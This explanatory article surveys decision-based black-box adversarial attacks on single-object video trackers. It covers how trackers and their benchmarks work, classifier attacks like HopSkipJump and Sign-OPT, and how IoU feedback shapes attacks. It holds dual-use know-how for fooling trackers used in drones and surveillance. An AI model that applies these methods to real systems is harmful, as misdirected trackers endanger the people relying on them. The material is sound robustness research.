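# Decision-based black-box adversarial attacks on video object tracking

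## What a video tracker does and what an output-only attacker sees

Visual object tracking means following one object through a video. A user or another program draws a box around the object in the first frame, and the tracker outputs one box for every later frame. The main difference from object detection is that the object can be anything, while a detector looks for categories it learned in training, such as cars or pedestrians. Trackers are used in video surveillance, autonomous driving, robotics, and drones that follow a person or vehicle. Nearly all accurate trackers use deep neural networks.

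A very small, well-chosen change to an image's pixels can make a deep network give a wrong answer while a human viewer notices nothing. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, the change a perturbation, and the procedure that finds it an adversarial attack. Most of this research deals with image classifiers, and only a small part covers decision-based black-box attacks on trackers. In these attacks, the attacker can submit frames and read the boxes the tracker returns, but has no access to its weights, gradients or confidence scores. The attacker must work out a harmful perturbation from the boxes alone. Each run of the tracker on an input the attacker chose is called a query.

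Multi-object trackers have their own attack literature, which the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists separately. Below, "tracker" always means a model that follows a single target.

### One frame through a tracker

SiamRPN++ is a convenient example, since several of the early attack papers chose it as their victim. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *SiamRPN++*, built it on a simple idea: keep a picture of the target from the first frame and look for the best match in every later one. That picture is the template, a crop that measures 127 by 127 pixels. When a new frame arrives, the tracker goes through these steps:

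1. It crops a search region around the position of its last box. A target seldom moves far between two neighbouring frames, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*, point out, so there is little reason to search the whole image. The crop grows and shrinks with the last box, and the tracker rescales it to 255 by 255 pixels.
2. A convolutional network turns the template and the search region into feature maps, grids of numbers that describe what the image shows at each place.
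3. The tracker slides the template's features over those of the search region and computes how well they match at each position. In symbols, f(z, x) = φ(z) ∗ φ(x) + b, where z is the template, x the search region, φ the network, ∗ the sliding comparison (cross-correlation) and b a constant offset.
4. From the match, further layers compute a score for every candidate position and four corrections to go with it. Two of the corrections move the centre of the box and two change its width and height.
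5. The tracker lowers the scores of candidates far from the last position. This bell-shaped weighting is common in trackers of this type, according to Chen, Yan and colleagues, in *One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention*.
6. The candidate with the highest remaining score wins. Its corrected box is the output, and the next search region forms around it.

Li and colleagues measured 35 frames a second on a Titan Xp graphics card, or about 29 milliseconds per round. An output-only attacker sees step 6 but none of the earlier steps.

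Because of step 6, a wrong box also puts the next search region in the wrong place. After a few such errors, the tracker may be searching a patch of image that no longer contains the target. The growing distance between box and target is usually called drift.

### Four kinds of tracker

*IoU Attack* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2021) sorts trackers by whether they keep learning while they run. SiamRPN++ does not. It belongs to the Siamese family, named for the twin branches that process the template and search region, and it is fast because its template and weights stay fixed from the second frame on. The drawback, according to *Robust Long-Term Object Tracking via Improved Discriminative Model Prediction* (2020), is that Siamese trackers cannot use information from the background or from frames they have already processed. Li and colleagues, who developed SiamRPN++, reported that it still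 lost its target more often than the best updating trackers, which they attributed to its lack of updates.

DiMP, which *Learning Discriminative Model Prediction for Tracking* (2019) introduced, does update. Instead of a fixed picture it keeps a small classifier that separates this particular target from this particular background. The classifier consists of the weights w of a single convolutional layer. *Know Your Surroundings* (2020), which uses DiMP as a component, gives the quantity that the tracker minimises to find them:

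L(w) = (1/|S|) Σ ‖r(τ_w(x), c)‖² + ‖λw‖²

S is a set of training images, which DiMP makes at the start from altered copies of the first frame. For each image, x is the features and c is the target's known position. The function r measures how far the classifier's output τ_w(x) is from the correct output, and the last term keeps the weights small. As the video runs, the tracker updates the model using later frames. In each new frame, the classifier scores a wide search region to find the target's centre, and a second branch then fits a box there, as *Probabilistic Regression for Visual Tracking* (2020) describes.

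Long-term tracking is harder because the target may leave the picture and come back. *High-Performance Long-Term Tracking with Meta-Updater* (2020), which introduced the tracker LTMU, reports that this happens 12 times per video on average in the long-term part of the VOT2018 benchmark, for about 40 frames each time. Long-term trackers therefore add a re-detection module, which searches for the target after the tracker loses it. LTMU also has a meta-updater, a learned component that guides when the tracker should update its model of the target's appearance. These additions take time to run, and LTMU processes about 13 frames a second.

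Transformer trackers are the newest family. A transformer is a network in which every patch of the input can exchange information with every other patch. Older designs process the template and the search region separately, then compare them. OSTrack, introduced in *Joint Feature Learning and Relation Modeling for Tracking* (Ye, Chang and colleagues, 2022), feeds both into one transformer, so the template influences how the network represents the search region. In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit OSTrack and the related MixFormer with much better discrimination than the older designs. They also describe more recent drone trackers that save computation by skipping some of the network's layers when a frame looks easy.

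An attacker outside the system doesn't see these differences, because each tracker takes in frames and returns a box. Jia and colleagues note that a measure of overlap between boxes therefore suits any of these trackers.

### How benchmarks score a tracker

That measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones, and it falls quickly as boxes move apart. If two 100-by-100-pixel boxes start in the same place and one moves sideways by 50 pixels, they still share half of each box, but their IoU is only one third because the shared area is 5,000 pixels and the total area is 15,000.

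Two scores, success and precision, summarise a tracker's accuracy over a whole video. The success score is the area under a curve that plots, for each threshold from 0 to 1, the share of frames in which the predicted box's IoU with the true box exceeds that threshold. This area equals the average IoU over all frames. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box lies within a set distance of the true centre. *Good Features to Correlate for Visual Tracking* (2017) gives the usual limit as 20 pixels.

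Benchmarks such as OTB100 (100 videos) and LaSOT (1,400 much longer videos) compute these scores by one-pass evaluation. The tracker starts from the true box in the first frame and runs to the end without correction. If it loses the target early, it will usually score close to zero for the rest of the video.

The VOT challenge, a yearly competition, long used a different protocol. When the predicted box no longer overlaps the true one, the test software counts a failure and restarts the tracker with the true box five frames later, as *Fast Visual Object Tracking with Rotated Bounding Boxes* (2019) explains. The protocol yields three measures. Accuracy is the average IoU while tracking works. Robustness is the number of failures, so lower is better. Expected average overlap (EAO) estimates the average overlap a tracker would reach on a typical short video without restarts, according to *Beyond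 standard benchmarks* (2016). The software estimates that overlap for each video length in a chosen range and takes the mean. Failures lower EAO because a tracker that is not restarted gains no overlap after it fails.

The same attack can score very differently under different evaluation protocols. Suppose a tracker holds an IoU of 0.7 on a 500-frame video until an attack makes it lose the target at frame 100, and it never recovers on its own. In one-pass evaluation, its success falls from 0.7 to 0.14. The VOT protocol restarts the tracker a few frames after the failure. If it then keeps the target, accuracy stays at 0.7 and the attack counts as a single failure. An attacker who wants a bad VOT score has to make the tracker fail repeatedly.

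Real results show the same pattern. When Yan and colleagues attacked SiamRPN++ with full knowledge of the model, its accuracy on VOT2018 fell only moderately, from 0.600 to 0.486, but its robustness value rose from 0.234 to 2.074 and its EAO fell from 0.414 to 0.073.

The robustness value on VOT2018 appears to be the number of failures per hundred frames. Jia and colleagues report both the value and the raw number of failures for three unattacked trackers: 0.239 for 51 failures (SiamRPN++), 0.145 for 31 (DiMP) and 0.702 for 150 (LTMU). The ratio is the same each time, which is consistent with failures per hundred frames on a set of about 21,000 frames. By this measure, the attack by Yan and colleagues increased SiamRPN++'s failures from about 50 to about 440 across 60 videos.

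LTMU, a long-term tracker, has the best accuracy of the three (0.624) but the worst EAO, at 0.195 against 0.413 for SiamRPN++ and 0.427 for DiMP. It does badly on this short-term benchmark even without an attack, so a low EAO under attack means little unless it is compared with the unattacked EAO.

### What an attacker may know

Researchers classify attackers by their access to the model under attack. The usual categories come from image classification, where the output is a label such as "cat" with a confidence score. The table applies these categories to trackers.

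| Type of attack | What the attacker has | What this means for a tracker |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything inside the victim, including weights and gradients | The full map of scores over the search region, and the exact effect of each pixel on it |
| Transfer-based | A different model that the attacker owns | No view of the victim; the attacker computes the perturbation on another tracker and hopes that it carries over |
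| Score-based | The victim's outputs with their confidence scores | The box, plus the score of the winning candidate or of all candidates |
| Decision-based | The victim's final output only | One box per frame: four numbers |

The last three rows are all black-box attacks, but they differ in how much the attacker sees. A score-based attacker can see the correct candidate's score fall gradually long before the box moves, whereas a decision-based attacker learns nothing until the box changes.

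Researchers tend to regard decision-based attacks as the most realistic kind because, as *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) argues for classifiers, most deployed systems return only a label. These attacks need many queries, often up to tens of thousands on classifiers according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026). The argument from realism also assumes that the attacker can submit frames to the tracker and read its boxes. Every customer of a web service that labels photographs has this kind of access, but it isn't clear that anyone has it to a tracker on board a drone.

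### Limits on the perturbation, and the attacker's goal

An attack is interesting only if the change to the frame is small, because anyone can make a tracker fail by painting the frame black. There are several ways to measure the size of the change.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. These values normally run from 0 to 255. Under a limit of 8, a mid-grey value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about three per cent of the full range. Most people would not notice this in a video. Chen and colleagues used a limit of 16.

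The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so it measures the total amount of change regardless of how the attacker spreads it. Shifting every colour value in a search region of 255 by 255 pixels by 8 gives the same L2 norm as flipping one block of 8 by 8 pixels from black to white. The shift is faint, but a viewer would spot the block at once. For this reason, some papers add SSIM, a similarity index that compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch and gives 1 for identical images. SSIM matches human judgement better than the L2 norm does, but it doesn't guarantee that a viewer will miss the change.

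Attacks on trackers usually set a maximum perturbation size and do as much damage as possible within it, which is the formulation Liang and colleagues give. *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) instead minimizes the perturbation needed to achieve a given failure. Results from the two versions are hard to compare because one holds the perturbation size constant and the other the damage.

Guo and colleagues also define the attacker's two possible goals precisely. An untargeted attack only has to make the tracker lose its target, which means that in every frame, the box on the perturbed frame must have an IoU of 0 with the box the tracker outputs on the clean frame. They use the clean prediction in place of the true box because the attacker is given the true box only for the first frame. A targeted attack has to make the tracker follow a path the attacker chooses, with the centre of the box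 at a given point in each frame. In their experiments, a centre less than 20 pixels from that point counted as a success.

The targeted version is more alarming, because a drone that follows a false path goes where the attacker wants. It is also often harder. With full access to a SiamRPN tracker, Guo and colleagues steered the box to the chosen point in 74.6 per cent of frames on OTB100 when the tracker used a small backbone network (AlexNet), but in only 23.8 per cent when it used the larger ResNet-50.

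### The first attacks on trackers

Attacks on trackers began in 2019, several years after those on classifiers, and the early ones were white-box. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Wiyatno and Xu, who designed a visible texture for use in the physical world. When the target moved in front of the texture, a simple tracker named GOTURN began tracking the texture instead.

SPARK, the method of Guo and colleagues, perturbs the video's pixels. It carries the perturbation from one frame to the next and adds only a small correction, which takes two optimisation steps on most frames. On OTB100 it cut the AlexNet tracker's precision from 85.3 to 6.4 per cent, changing each colour value by about one grey level on average.

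The Cooling-Shrinking Attack does its heavy computation in advance. Yan and colleagues trained a separate network to produce noise that lowers the tracker's scores at the target's location and shrinks the predicted box. The trained network takes less than 9 milliseconds per frame and cut SiamRPN++'s success score on OTB100 from 0.696 to 0.349.

Chen and colleagues changed only the target's image in the first frame, which supplies the template. This lowered the precision of SiamRPN++ on the same benchmark from 91.4 to 33.7 per cent. Random noise in the same place lowered it only to 85.0 per cent, so most of the drop was due to the direction of the change.

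All three methods need the victim's gradients, or at least those of a very similar model. An attacker without them could compute a perturbation on their own tracker and hope that it also works on the victim, but early results were discouraging. Guo and colleagues tested this with three versions of one tracker that differed only in the backbone network. Perturbations computed on the AlexNet version were very damaging to that version but lowered the ResNet-50 version's precision by only 2.0 points. The largest drop among the six transfers was 16.1 points, which Guo and colleagues considered huge, and the other five were between 2.0 and 7.5 points.

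Yan and colleagues reported that their noise transfers well to other trackers, but the effect they measured was modest. On LaSOT, the noise lowered DiMP's success score from 0.559 to 0.492. It lowered the score of SiamRPN++, the tracker they trained it on, from 0.496 to 0.180, a drop nearly five times as large.

An outsider could rarely use these attacks because, as Jia and colleagues noted in 2021, attackers in real applications rarely know a tracker's structure and parameters. They assumed that an attacker sees only the predicted boxes and built IoU Attack, which searches for noise frame by frame. Their method borrows from earlier attacks on image classifiers that search using only the predicted labels.

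## How label-only attacks work on image classifiers

Decision-based attacks on image classifiers are also called hard-label attacks, because the attacker sees only the label. If any wrong label counts as success, each query has two possible results, so it yields one bit of information.

An image with d colour values is a point in d-dimensional space. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in ImageNet experiments, d is 150,528. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surface where the label changes is the decision boundary. The attacker wants the point just across the boundary that is closest to the original photograph, usually by the L2 norm. Small changes to an image far from the boundary do not change its label, so the attacker has to search a narrow zone around the boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization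 for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains.

### Boundary Attack

The obvious approach is to move away from the photograph in a random direction until the label changes. This works, but Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the resulting perturbations are orders of magnitude larger than those of white-box attacks. Their own method, Boundary Attack, runs the other way. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original:

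1. Draw every colour value at random between 0 and 255, and repeat until the classifier gives a wrong label. An attacker who wants one particular label starts from any image that has it.
2. Take a small random step sideways, adjusted so that the new image is exactly as far from the original as the old one. Query the classifier. If the label is now correct, discard the step and draw another.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step inward, towards the original, and query again. Keep the new image only if its label is wrong.
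4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the inward steps have shrunk to almost nothing.

Over many rounds, the image moves along the boundary to a point close to the original. The attack adjusts both step lengths as it goes. If the sideways step is short enough that the boundary is nearly flat over that distance, about half of these steps should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the step is too long and the attack shortens it. IoU Attack later combined a sideways step with an outward one to attack trackers.

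Boundary Attack found very small perturbations. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, the median squared perturbation per colour value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, against 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, another white-box method. A simple gradient attack failed completely on classifiers trained with defensive distillation, a defence that makes the gradients vanish. Boundary Attack still succeeded because it doesn't use gradients, though its squared perturbations were 1.2 times as large as on undefended classifiers for handwritten digits and 2.3 times as large for small photographs.

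The attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image. At the 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute on Google's image-recognition service, that would take about 11 hours. An attacker can stop much earlier, though. In one example, a person would have seen only a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labeled the image a Dalmatian.

### Finding the boundary by binary search

Boundary Attack never measures where the boundary is, although doing so takes few queries. The label must change somewhere on the straight line from the original photograph to any misclassified image. The attacker queries the midpoint. If the label there is wrong, the boundary lies in the half nearer the original; otherwise, it lies in the other half. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1024 of its original length, and twenty narrow it to less than a millionth.

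Binary search assumes that the label changes only once along the line. If it changes several times, the search may find a crossing that isn't the nearest. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends using binary search by itself only within a small region, and doing a fine-grained scan first if the attacker knows little about where the boundary is.

### HopSkipJump

Another weakness of Boundary Attack is that it discards every failed step, even though each one shows a direction that leads back to the correct label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both successes and failures to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that leads straight across it.

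Each round begins with a binary search, which gives a point x just on the wrong-label side of the boundary. The attack then draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, all of length 1, moves a tiny distance δ from x along each, and queries the classifier once per direction. Let φ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The estimated normal is

v = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b

where φ̄ is the average of the B values of φ. Apart from φ̄, this is an average of the random directions, each weighted by plus or minus one.

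The average points roughly the right way because every random direction has a component across the boundary and a component along it. On a nearly flat boundary, the component across it decides the label. Multiplying by φ makes that component always point towards the wrong-label side, so it adds up over the batch, while the components along the boundary point in random directions and largely cancel. Since x is never exactly on the boundary, one label comes up more often than the other, and subtracting the average φ̄ removes much of the noise this causes.

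The attack next moves from x along v. In round t, it first tries a step of the current distance to the original image divided by √t, and halves the step until the classifier mislabels the resulting image. The next round starts with a new binary search towards the original. The batch size grows from 100 queries in the first round to 500 in the twenty-fifth, because later rounds need a more accurate estimate of the normal.

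HopSkipJump was a large improvement over Boundary Attack in 2019. After 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, its median L2 distance was 2.30, against 31.95 for Boundary Attack. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, as in this experiment, a distance of 2.30 means a typical change of 1.5 grey levels per value. Forcing one particular wrong label was much harder. After 20,000 queries, the median distance for this targeted attack was still 10.95, compared with 0.84 for the untargeted attack.

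### Sign-OPT

Sign-OPT treats the attack as a search for the best direction. Let x₀ be the original photograph, y₀ its correct label, f the classifier and θ a direction. The distance to the boundary along the ray in that direction is

g(θ) = min { λ > 0 : f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀ }

The direction with the smallest g gives the smallest perturbation. Although the label changes abruptly from right to wrong, g usually changes smoothly as the ray turns, so the attacker can reduce it step by step, as in ordinary optimisation.

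An earlier attack called OPT estimated the slope of g directly by turning the ray slightly in a random direction u, measuring g again, and using the difference g(θ + εu) − g(θ). Every measurement of g needs a binary search, so one estimate from 200 random directions at ten queries each would take 2,000 queries.

Cheng and colleagues noticed that the sign of the difference is enough, and that it costs one query. The attacker goes out along the turned ray to the old distance g(θ) and asks for the label there. If it is wrong, the boundary on the new ray must be closer, and the sign is −1. If it is correct, the boundary is farther away and the sign is +1. Averaging over Q random directions gives the estimated gradient

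ĝ = (1/Q) Σ sign(g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ)) u_q

and the attack updates θ to θ − ηĝ, where a short line search sets the step size η. It then measures g for the new direction by binary search and starts again. Cheng and colleagues used 200 directions per estimate, after finding that smaller numbers slowed the search but did not change where it ended. For the starting direction they measured g along 100 random rays and took the best. DIMBA, an attack on the frame that starts a tracker, builds on Sign-OPT.

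In the original experiments, Sign-OPT needed five to ten times fewer queries than earlier methods. On ResNet-50, it brought the L2 distance below 3.0 for 8 per cent of images after 4,000 queries, 50 per cent after 30,000 and 90 per cent after 160,000. Boundary Attack reached 41.6 per cent after 160,000. HopSkipJump was slightly faster than Sign-OPT at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation. Their similar performance isn't surprising, since both average random directions weighted by plus or minus one and use one query for each direction.

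### Why a direction costs more than a distance

Measuring a distance along one line takes few queries, even at high precision. For the L2 norm, HopSkipJump's stopping rule sets a precision of 1 part in d^1.5, where d is the number of values in the image. For an image with 150,528 values, this is about 1 part in 58 million, which binary search reaches in 26 queries. Estimating a direction takes far more queries because the direction has 150,528 components and each query returns only one bit.

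Xu and colleagues give a formula for how good an estimate is. If the attacker uses q random directions at right angles to one another, the expected squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is

(2(q − 1)/π + 1) / d

A value of 1 would mean a perfect estimate. With 200 directions and 150,528 colour values, the formula gives 0.00085, so the cosine is about 0.03 and the estimate is more than 88 degrees from the true gradient. Reducing the angle to 45 degrees would take about 118,000 queries. Even one query for each of the 150,528 perpendicular directions would leave an angle of about 37 degrees, because each query gives only the sign of the slope, not its steepness.

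These attacks work even with a poor gradient estimate because a short step in any direction that is even slightly downhill reduces the distance to the boundary. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.03 with the true gradient, a short step along it makes about 3 per cent of the progress that an equally short step along the true gradient would, and the attack makes up for this with many rounds.

The formula also implies that an attacker needs fewer queries when d is smaller. On the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, d is 3,072, and the same 200 queries give a cosine of about 0.2. On large images, an attacker can get part of this benefit by drawing the random directions from a smaller space. Xu and colleagues use one with 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the original number, which makes the cosine within that space four times as large. This saves queries only if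 the smaller space contains perturbations that fool the classifier.

### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks need far fewer queries to reach a given perturbation size, and Xu and colleagues compared several ways of achieving this. Their basic method, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. It combines a running record of past updates with the current direction to predict where the search is heading, then estimates the gradient at the predicted point. A variant marked "S" also searches the smaller space described above. PARS-OPT adds surrogate models, which are classifiers the attacker owns. The attacker uses their gradients to choose directions to try, then queries the victim model to measure how useful each one is.

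The table gives the mean L2 distance that untargeted attacks reached on Swin Transformer, an ImageNet classifier. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 10 means each colour value typically changes by 6 to 7 grey levels.

| Attack | What it adds | After 2,000 queries | After 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | – | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | – | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | Momentum | 41.91 | 7.21 |
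| ARS-OPT-S | Momentum, smaller search space | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT | Momentum, two surrogate models | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone helps only modestly here, and it did not help on another classifier, Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT finished at 9.30 after 10,000 queries and plain Sign-OPT at 8.79. The proof that ARS-OPT converges much faster, with an error that shrinks as 1/T² over T rounds instead of (ln T)/T, covers an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that g is smooth and convex. A neural network's boundary need not give a convex g.

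Surrogates make a much bigger difference. The clearest evidence comes from an attack on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the typical change was below about 8 grey levels per value. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4 per cent of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7 per cent and PARS-OPT with two surrogates on 78.8 per cent. Prior-OPT, an older method without momentum, reached 73.4 per cent with the same two surrogates, so most of the gain over Sign-OPT came from the surrogates. Using surrogates requires models similar to the victim and makes the attack partly transfer-based. Surrogates helped much less when the attacker wanted a particular label. On Swin Transformer, after 20,000 queries, the targeted version of ARS-OPT reached a distance of 6.96 without surrogates and PARS-OPT reached 6.90 with two.

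These numbers are not comparable with those from 2019. HopSkipJump's median distance of 2.30 after 5,000 queries came from attacking ResNet-50 on 100 images. Xu and colleagues ran the same attack against Inception-v4 on 1,000 images and got a mean distance of 17.92 after 6,000 queries. The differences in victim model, image size, test set and type of average could all contribute to the gap, so only comparisons within one paper show whether a method has improved.

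Other attacks do not estimate gradients. If the limit is on the L-infinity norm, the strongest perturbation often changes every colour value by the full permitted amount r, so the attacker only has to choose a plus or minus sign for each value. RayS, an attack from 2020, starts with all plus signs. It flips the signs in one half of the image and then the other, keeping each flip that shortens the distance to the decision boundary, then repeats this with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

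RayS uses up queries by running a binary search for the boundary distance of each flip it considers promising. *ADBA* (2024) avoids this by comparing two candidate flips at the same distance r. If only one produces a wrong label, the attack keeps that one after two queries. If both do, it lowers r until it can separate them. The best value to try next is the median distance at which such candidates meet the boundary, because each candidate then has an even chance of success. If the two outcomes are independent, this maximizes the probability that exactly one succeeds. In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, *ADBA* reports higher efficiency than four leading decision-based attacks.

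Most recently, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that most attacks waste queries because they start the search in a bad direction, using random noise or a uniform pattern. Their method, DPAttack, derives its starting direction from the image being attacked. It splits the image into small blocks, measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies from block to block, and generates noise with the same mix of frequencies, keeping only the sign of each value. The method is based on their observation that classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images, although the correlation was weak in some colour channels and negative in others.

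This direction takes no queries to generate and is much better than a random one. On ResNet-50, the average L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 (about 20 grey levels) along this direction, compared with 0.363 (about 93 grey levels) along Gaussian noise and 0.354 along ADBA's uniform pattern. A change of 20 grey levels is still too visible for most purposes, but the search has to reduce it by far less than it would from a random direction.

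The noise also comes in patches of the same sign, and DPAttack flips whole patches instead of cutting through them as RayS does. This reduces the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet image to between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the block size. Liu and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer queries than the best earlier label-only attacks, particularly on small query budgets. They say a poor start does the most harm when the budget is below 100 queries. They also describe TtBA, a competing attack that estimates gradients. It combines the current perturbation direction with an estimate of the boundary's normal and uses the boundary's curvature to detect when the search is stuck.

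Such small budgets are possible partly because the attack only needs to approximate the gradient. Liu and colleagues cite experiments with SignHunter, a score-based attack, in which getting the signs right for the 20 to 30 per cent of values with the largest gradients gave success rates above 70 per cent.

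## What changes when the target is a tracker

A label-only attacker on a classifier submits one image and gets back one label. An attacker on a tracker submits a series of frames and gets back a box for each, and each box depends on where the tracker looked for the target. The boxes make part of the attacker's search easier than it is on a classifier. The tracker's memory makes other parts harder, although it can also help the attacker.

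### A box gives graded feedback

Take a target that measures 80 by 60 pixels, and suppose the attacker's noise moves the predicted box sideways by x pixels without changing its size. The old and new boxes share a strip 80 − x pixels wide and together span 80 + x, so for errors of up to 80 pixels

IoU = (80 − x) / (80 + x)

An error of 20 pixels gives an IoU of 0.60, 40 pixels gives 0.33, and 80 or more gives 0.

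An attacker can use the tracker's output box to compare two failed attempts. If one noise pattern moves the box by 20 pixels and another by 25, the tracker still has its target both times, but the second pattern is a better starting point for the next attempt because it leaves less overlap with the original box (0.52 against 0.60). When a classifier returns only a label, two correctly labelled images give the attacker the same output, and finding out which is closer to a wrong label requires locating the decision boundary. *DIMBA* (Yin, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) attributes this difference to tracking being a regression problem with a continuous output, so even a slight change in the perturbation may change the result.

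Knowing how far the box moved improves a gradient estimate only modestly. If IoU changes smoothly and the attacker measures its slope along q random orthogonal directions, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is q/d, where d is again the number of colour values. For 200 directions on a 224 by 224 pixel image, the cosine is 0.036, compared with 0.029 using signs alone. The attacker benefits more from not having to find a boundary first. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump can use a single query to estimate a direction only at or very near the boundary, whereas IoU can start to fall as soon as the attacker perturbs the clean frame.

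The IoU need not fall smoothly as noise increases. A little noise alters the winning candidate's corrections slightly, but when a different candidate wins, the box can jump or stay where it was. As Chen and colleagues point out, a classifier fails once the second-ranked class overtakes the correct one, but in a Siamese tracker many candidates lead to nearly the same box around the target. The attack has to lower the scores of a whole group of them, and until it does, the IoU may stay close to 1.

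IoU also combines position and size errors into one number. A correctly centered box with half the width and height of the target has an IoU of 0.25, and so does a full-sized box shifted sideways by 60% of its width. The shifted box puts the next search region in the wrong place, while the smaller box only shrinks that region. An attacker who keeps all four box coordinates can distinguish the two errors.

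### When the boxes no longer overlap

Once the boxes separate, IoU is 0 however far apart they are. *Generalized Intersection Over Union* (Rezatofighi, Tsoi and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a plateau that makes IoU impossible to optimise for separated boxes. That paper is about training object detectors, as is *Distance-IoU Loss* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which reports 1,715,000 simulated cases of a box that has to move onto a target box. With plain IoU as the training signal, boxes that started with no overlap never moved.

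How much the plateau at zero IoU hinders an attacker depends on the goal. If the goal is zero overlap, as in the untargeted attack that Guo and colleagues defined, an attacker who reaches the plateau has succeeded in that frame and can turn to reducing the noise. The plateau is a bigger problem if the attacker wants to push the box so far away that the tracker can't find the target again. In a targeted attack, the plateau comes at the start. The attacker often wants the box far from the target, so all the first attempts may have an IoU of 0 with the desired box.

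The simplest remedy is to measure the distance between the centres of the boxes, although this ignores their size. Generalised IoU (GIoU) takes size into account. Stanford University's *Generalized Intersection over Union* gives the formula

GIoU = IoU − (area of C outside both boxes) / (area of C)

where C is the smallest box that encloses both. GIoU runs from −1 to 1 and keeps falling as separated boxes move further apart. Distance-IoU (DIoU), the measure that Zheng and colleagues proposed, instead subtracts the squared distance between the centres, divided by the squared diagonal of C. Here are the values for the 80-by-60-pixel target:

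| Error of the predicted box | Centre distance (pixels) | IoU | GIoU | DIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels sideways | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 40 pixels sideways | 40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 80 pixels sideways | 80 | 0 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 100 pixels sideways | 100 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| 80 pixels sideways and 60 down | 100 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 240 pixels sideways | 240 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.54 |

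GIoU has the same value for a diagonal error of 100 pixels as for a sideways error of 240 pixels, because a diagonal shift leaves two large empty corners in the enclosing box. An attacker who minimised GIoU would therefore favour diagonal shifts. This is the wrong choice against a tracker with a square search region, because the target leaves the square soonest when the box moves straight sideways, up or down. DIoU follows the centre distance much more closely.

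Zheng and colleagues instead criticise GIoU for slow training, especially when one box is directly beside or above the other. This matters less to an attacker who only ranks candidates, because even a small difference in GIoU is enough to rank them.

### No class boundary and no true box

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a tracker's box can be wrong by degrees, so the attacker has to decide how low the IoU must fall to count as a failure. A sideways error of one pixel on the 80-pixel-wide target gives an IoU of 0.975, which is too small an error to count. The box has to move about 27 pixels sideways to reach a threshold of 0.5, about 53 to reach 0.2, and 80 to reach zero overlap. A lower threshold usually takes more noise or more queries, so two attacks with different thresholds solve different problems.

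Jia and colleagues stop attacking a frame when the IoU score falls below a preset value or the noise reaches its maximum. Yin and colleagues use a threshold to create an artificial boundary. They combine accuracy and robustness over the video into one score, then use it to find the smallest perturbation along a given direction that does about as much damage as a heavy starting perturbation. This gives them the distance that Sign-OPT needs for each direction.

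Other label-only methods could attack a tracker in the same way. Brendel and colleagues designed Boundary Attack to accept almost any definition of success, as long as the attacker can find one input that meets it. Their examples include pushing the correct label out of a classifier's top few guesses and, outside computer vision, criteria based on word-error rates. A rule such as "IoU below 0.5 counts as a wrong label" would work, but the attack would ignore the difference between an IoU of 0.95 and one of 0.55.

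The attacker also needs a reference to compare the boxes with. Jia and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, use the clean prediction. They reason that good trackers are nearly always right, so a tracker that moves away from its clean output is getting worse.

The clean box is closer to the true box on some benchmarks than on others. On OTB100, SiamRPN++ without any attack has a precision of 90.5 per cent. On LaSOT's longer videos, Nakka and Salzmann's *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers* reports only 53.7 per cent for a version with a smaller backbone network. In frames where the clean box is already wrong, pushing the tracker away from it may do no damage or even help. Benchmarks score trackers against the true box, so this wasted effort makes an attack look weaker.

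"Clean prediction" also becomes ambiguous once the tracker starts to drift. It can mean the box from a second copy of the tracker that has seen only clean frames, or the box that the attacked tracker outputs when given a clean version of the current frame. The second kind becomes unreliable after the tracker has lost its target, because the tracker is searching in the wrong place. The pseudocode for IoU Attack requires a prediction on the clean frame but does not specify which kind.

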